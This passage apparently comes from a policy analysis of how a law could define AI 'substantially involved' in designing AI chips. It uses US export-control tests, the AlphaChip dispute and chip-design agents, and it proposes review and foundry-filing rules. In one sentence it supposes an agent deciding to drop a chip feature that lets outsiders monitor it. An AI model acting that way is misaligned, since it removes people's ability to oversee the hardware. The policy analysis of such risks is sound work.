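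A limit on shipments to China does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in November. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Most drafts on automated research give no such number for "substantial".

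The drafters also expected companies to split their data centres. Two separate sites that each rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies would stay below the limit, but the rule adds their scores together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Performance density solved the same problem for chips. Any threshold on computing power needs a way to handle splitting, and so would a law that counted each AI research project separately.

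### "Specially designed": catch, then release

American export rules also use the phrase "specially designed" to control many parts and programs by purpose. The test for whether something is specially designed has two steps, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* call "catch" and "release".

An item is caught if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function described in a controlled entry. A part, accessory or piece of software can also be caught simply because it is for use with a controlled item. That is a very wide class, since it includes every screw in a fighter jet. The definition then releases parts, accessories and software that meet one of several conditions, including these:

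- It is a simple item such as a screw, washer or spring.
- It does the same job, equally well and in an equivalent form, as something already in production for an uncontrolled product.
- Its developers knew that it would serve both controlled and uncontrolled products.
- Its developers made it for general use, with no particular product in mind.

A company that uses either of the last two conditions must have documents from the time of development to support its claim. The State Department applies a parallel definition to weapons, and the version on FindLaw lists design concepts, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts as possible evidence. If a manufacturer developed a pump for both a fighter jet and an airliner, but its only evidence is a memo written after an inspector called, the pump remains controlled.

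The other conditions help companies that can't know what the developer was thinking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe an exporter with a component that another company developed 20 years ago. The exporter may be able to show that the component is now used in ordinary consumer goods. A company can also ask for a review, and the Bureau can release an item if the Commerce, Defense and State departments all agree that it doesn't warrant control.

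The record-keeping condition is the best part for a drafter to borrow. A law could presume that AI was substantially involved in a project and let the developer rebut this with records, made during the work, showing that people chose the design. An account written afterwards would not count. The three-department review is also worth copying because it offers a quick way out of a broad class, which the US law on fentanyl-related drugs lacks.

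The release for general-purpose products would be a mistake in an AI law. It makes sense for bolts and pumps, because a general-purpose bolt adds little to a weapon. But the most capable AI systems are also the most general, so this release would exempt the large language models that worry legislators most. The release for products with both controlled and uncontrolled uses has a similar flaw. A laboratory could plan from the start to sell its chip-designing agent to washing machine makers, keep the marketing plan as evidence, and also use the agent to design AI chips.

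The "peculiarly responsible" test also has a weakness, because on a narrow reading it could cover an AI tool's less important contribution but not its more important one. Suppose a tool makes any chip 5 per cent faster. It would raise one chip's score from 4,700 to 4,935, past the export limit, and another's from 15,000 to 15,750. On the narrow reading, the tool is responsible only for the weaker chip reaching the limit, because the stronger one would have passed it anyway.

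### Controls on chip-design software

The Bureau of Industry and Security already applies the term "specially designed" to chip-design software. Its *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) controls software specially designed for developing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, which manufacturers need for the most advanced chips. In October 2022 the bureau also began to require a licence for sending China software specially designed for developing AI chips that exceed the bureau's performance limits. Both rules apply whether or not the software itself uses AI.

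The control is hard to apply because engineers use the same software for many kinds of chip. The bureau conceded that suppliers don't divide these programs by type of chip and that the "specially designed" requirement "can be difficult to ascertain". When it published the control, it didn't yet know which software features were particularly suited to the new transistors, and it asked the industry to identify those features.

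According to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022), the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, asked how the term applied to software that also designs chips without those transistors. An industry group said the three had between 5,000 and 10,000 customers, many of whom might need a licence depending on the answer. In May 2025 the US government imposed a blunter restriction, telling the suppliers to stop selling design software to China without a licence. It lifted the restriction about six weeks later.

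A law on AI "substantially involved" in chip design would have the same problem with shared tools. It would also have to distinguish the AI's work from the engineer's, which the export rule does not do.

### Where AI works in chip design

Engineers design a chip in stages, and AI now does some work at nearly all of them.

| Stage | What it produces | Examples of AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A plan for the computing units, memory and connections | Agents that propose and compare plans |
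| Register-transfer level | Code describing how data moves through the circuit at each tick of its clock | AlphaEvolve, and agents that write the code |
| Logic design | A network of logic gates that does what the code describes | Optimisation tools from Synopsys and Cadence |
| Physical design | The position of every component and wire | AlphaChip, and the same optimisation tools |
| Verification, throughout | Evidence that the design works as intended | Agents that write tests and look for faults |

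At the end, the designer sends a layout file to a foundry, the factory that makes the chip.

Google's AlphaChip works on physical design, placing large blocks, such as memory, on an empty chip one at a time. Software then scores the layout by estimating the length and crowding of the wires, and training adjusts AlphaChip to produce layouts that score better. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts. Google has used it in several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. For the sixth generation, the company said AlphaChip placed 25 blocks and shortened the wires by 6.2 per cent compared with its engineers' layouts.

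Other researchers disputed the results. A team at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques often did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued that the original comparisons were unfair. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not trained the system on earlier chips first, as the method requires, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Synopsys sells competing software and Google's researchers were defending their own work.

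This dispute resembles the one between the chemists in *Forbes*. If the law depended on how much AlphaChip improved a TPU, each side could call a qualified expert. A drafter could avoid this by making the law depend only on whether Google used AlphaChip to place the blocks, which Google's own records would show.

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, uses language models to write and improve code. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and that engineers had checked the change and included it in a forthcoming TPU. Google also disclosed in its paper that design software used later in the process had independently found the same saving, so the chip would have been the same without AlphaEvolve. A law that counted only AI contributions that changed the final design would exclude this one, although it is one of the best-known examples of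 AI improving AI hardware.

The optimisation tools from Synopsys and Cadence are less famous but much more common. An engineer sets targets for speed, power and area, and the tool tries different settings for the design software, learning which ones help. Twenty settings with five options each give 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations, too many to search by hand. Synopsys said in early 2023 that its customers had used its tool, DSO.ai, on 100 commercial chips. Samsung was already using it on phone processors in 2021.

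Language-model agents have moved into the earlier stages. In February 2026 Cadence announced ChipStack, an agent that writes design code and tests from an engineer's specification. In March the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had turned a 219-word description into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours, without human help. Verkor used an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no foundry could make that exact design, and a simple processor is far easier to design than an AI chip. But the agent worked through every stage from a short description to a layout file, which the older tools don't do. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have founded Ricursive Intelligence to pursue a cycle in which AI designs better chips, which are then used to train better AI.

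### Three cases and three ways to narrow the wording

The phrase "AI substantially involved in designing a chip" could cover a company that uses an optimiser to lay out a phone chip, another that uses the same tool on an accelerator (a chip built for AI), and a third that has a language-model agent write an accelerator's architecture. The optimiser does an enormous share of the work because it makes millions of small choices that no engineer reviews. The agent may write only 20 pages, but they shape the rest of the design. As with AI models, which cases count depends on whether the law measures the amount, speed, supervision or importance of the AI's work.

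A drafter could narrow the phrase by type of tool, by type of chip or by how independently the AI works.

| Rule | Optimiser, phone chip | Optimiser, accelerator | Agent writes accelerator's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrase | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Language-model agents only | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| AI chips only | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
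| Unsupervised work only | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Covered unless a person properly reviews it |

Narrowing the rule by type of tool gives the most sensible results today, but may not for long. The danger comes from what a tool decides, which can't be inferred from its underlying technique. Suppliers are combining the two kinds of tool, so an agent may run the optimiser, read the results and change the design. A company could also build a specialised system that invents architectures without using a language model, and the rule would miss it.

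### Deciding which chips are AI chips

Narrowing the definition by type of chip excludes phones and washing machines, if the law can define an AI chip. One draft treaty against superintelligence first defines "advanced computer chips" as those made with a manufacturing process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres. It then defines "AI chips" as advanced chips designed primarily for AI computations, possibly along with other hardware that can "effectively" be repurposed for AI. The drafters admit that an annex would have to make this more precise.

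The 28-nanometre limit is easy to apply because a foundry knows which process it uses, although process names no longer match any particular measurement on a modern chip. But the limit is very broad and includes the processors in phones, cars and televisions. The word "primarily" narrows the definition most. It excludes a phone chip, though the clause on repurposing might bring it back. Gaming chips are the hardest case because companies design them for graphics, but people also use them to train AI models. The drafters were therefore right to include some kind of repurposing clause.

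The export score would be more precise. The AI processor in Apple's A17 Pro, a phone chip, performs 35 trillion operations a second. If these are 8-bit operations, it scores 280, far below 4,800. Matching one H100 would take about 57 of these processors, even if connecting them caused no loss of performance. The treaty draft uses the same score to define a large cluster of chips, so the drafters could have used it for single chips too.

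The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds another measure, transistor count, for foundries that don't know what a customer's chip is for. Foundries presume that certain advanced chips are controlled, but under the original version a trusted packaging company could rebut this by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The A100 has about 54 billion and the A17 Pro about 19 billion, so the threshold clearly separates them. Transistor count is a poorer guide to performance than the score, but a company can estimate it from the physical chip without relying on the designer's description.

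Both measures leave out chips that AI developers need for other purposes. A network switch does almost no AI computation, but thousands of accelerators can't train a model together without switches. If a legislature wants to slow improvements to whole AI data centres, it should list networking and memory chips separately.

A limit on the type of chip also does not distinguish optimisers from agents. Google has used AlphaChip on several generations of TPUs, and optimisation tools are now a routine part of chip design. Requiring a permit for every AI chip that such tools helped to lay out would cover nearly all new AI chips, just as a low threshold for AI research would cover every leading laboratory.

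### Autonomy and the choice of goal

Narrowing the definition by autonomy seems closest to the fear of losing control, but a simple version would give odd results. Nobody approves each of an optimiser's millions of choices, so it works with less supervision than an agent whose 20-page plan three engineers read and debate. Yet the optimiser can only pursue the targets its user set, while the agent may decide to give the chip more memory or drop a feature that lets outsiders monitor what the chip is doing.

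The legal test should therefore be who chose the goals and the main features. A drafter could combine this test with a limit on the type of chip, so that the rule covers an AI system that chooses the architecture or writes the register-transfer code of a chip with a score of 4,800 or more. The rule would exempt systems whose choices a competent person reviewed and had the authority to change, as in California's privacy rules. It would not cover layout optimisers, nor would it cover AlphaEvolve's change, because Google's engineers checked it. It would cover an AI system that chose an accelerator's architecture without such a review, even if people did all the later work.

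This rule would have gaps because combining several conditions gives companies several ways to avoid it, as Schuett predicts in work on AI definitions. A company could plan a chip with a score of 4,700 and raise its speed later, so the law should use the higher of the planned and final scores. A company could also split one accelerator into several small chips in a single package, so the law should add their scores together. And a long series of layout improvements, each too small to matter, might produce much better AI chips without any AI choosing an architecture.

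Chip design has one advantage for enforcement, because a designer has to send its layout to a foundry and very few foundries can make the most advanced chips. A laboratory, by contrast, can start using a new model within minutes of finishing it. The law could require the chip designer to file a statement when it sends the layout, naming the AI systems that chose the main features and the people who reviewed them, along with records made during the work. The foundry would refuse any order without proof of filing. It couldn't tell from the layout whether the statement was true, but an advanced chip usually takes months to make, so inspectors would have time to check the records before anyone could use the chip.
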